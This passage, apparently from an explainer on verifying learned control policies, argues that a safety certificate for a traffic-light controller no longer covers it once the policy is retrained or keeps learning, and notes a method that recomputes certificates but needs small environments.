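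For the same reason, the certificate no longer holds once anyone changes the policy after the test, even to fix a fault. Retraining the light to clear queues faster after concerts may alter what it does for ambulances, and only a new test with fresh requirements would cover the new version. A controller that keeps learning on the street changes continually, so no single test covers it for long. Dann and colleagues compute a new certificate before every run, but their method needs an environment small enough to count what happens in every state.
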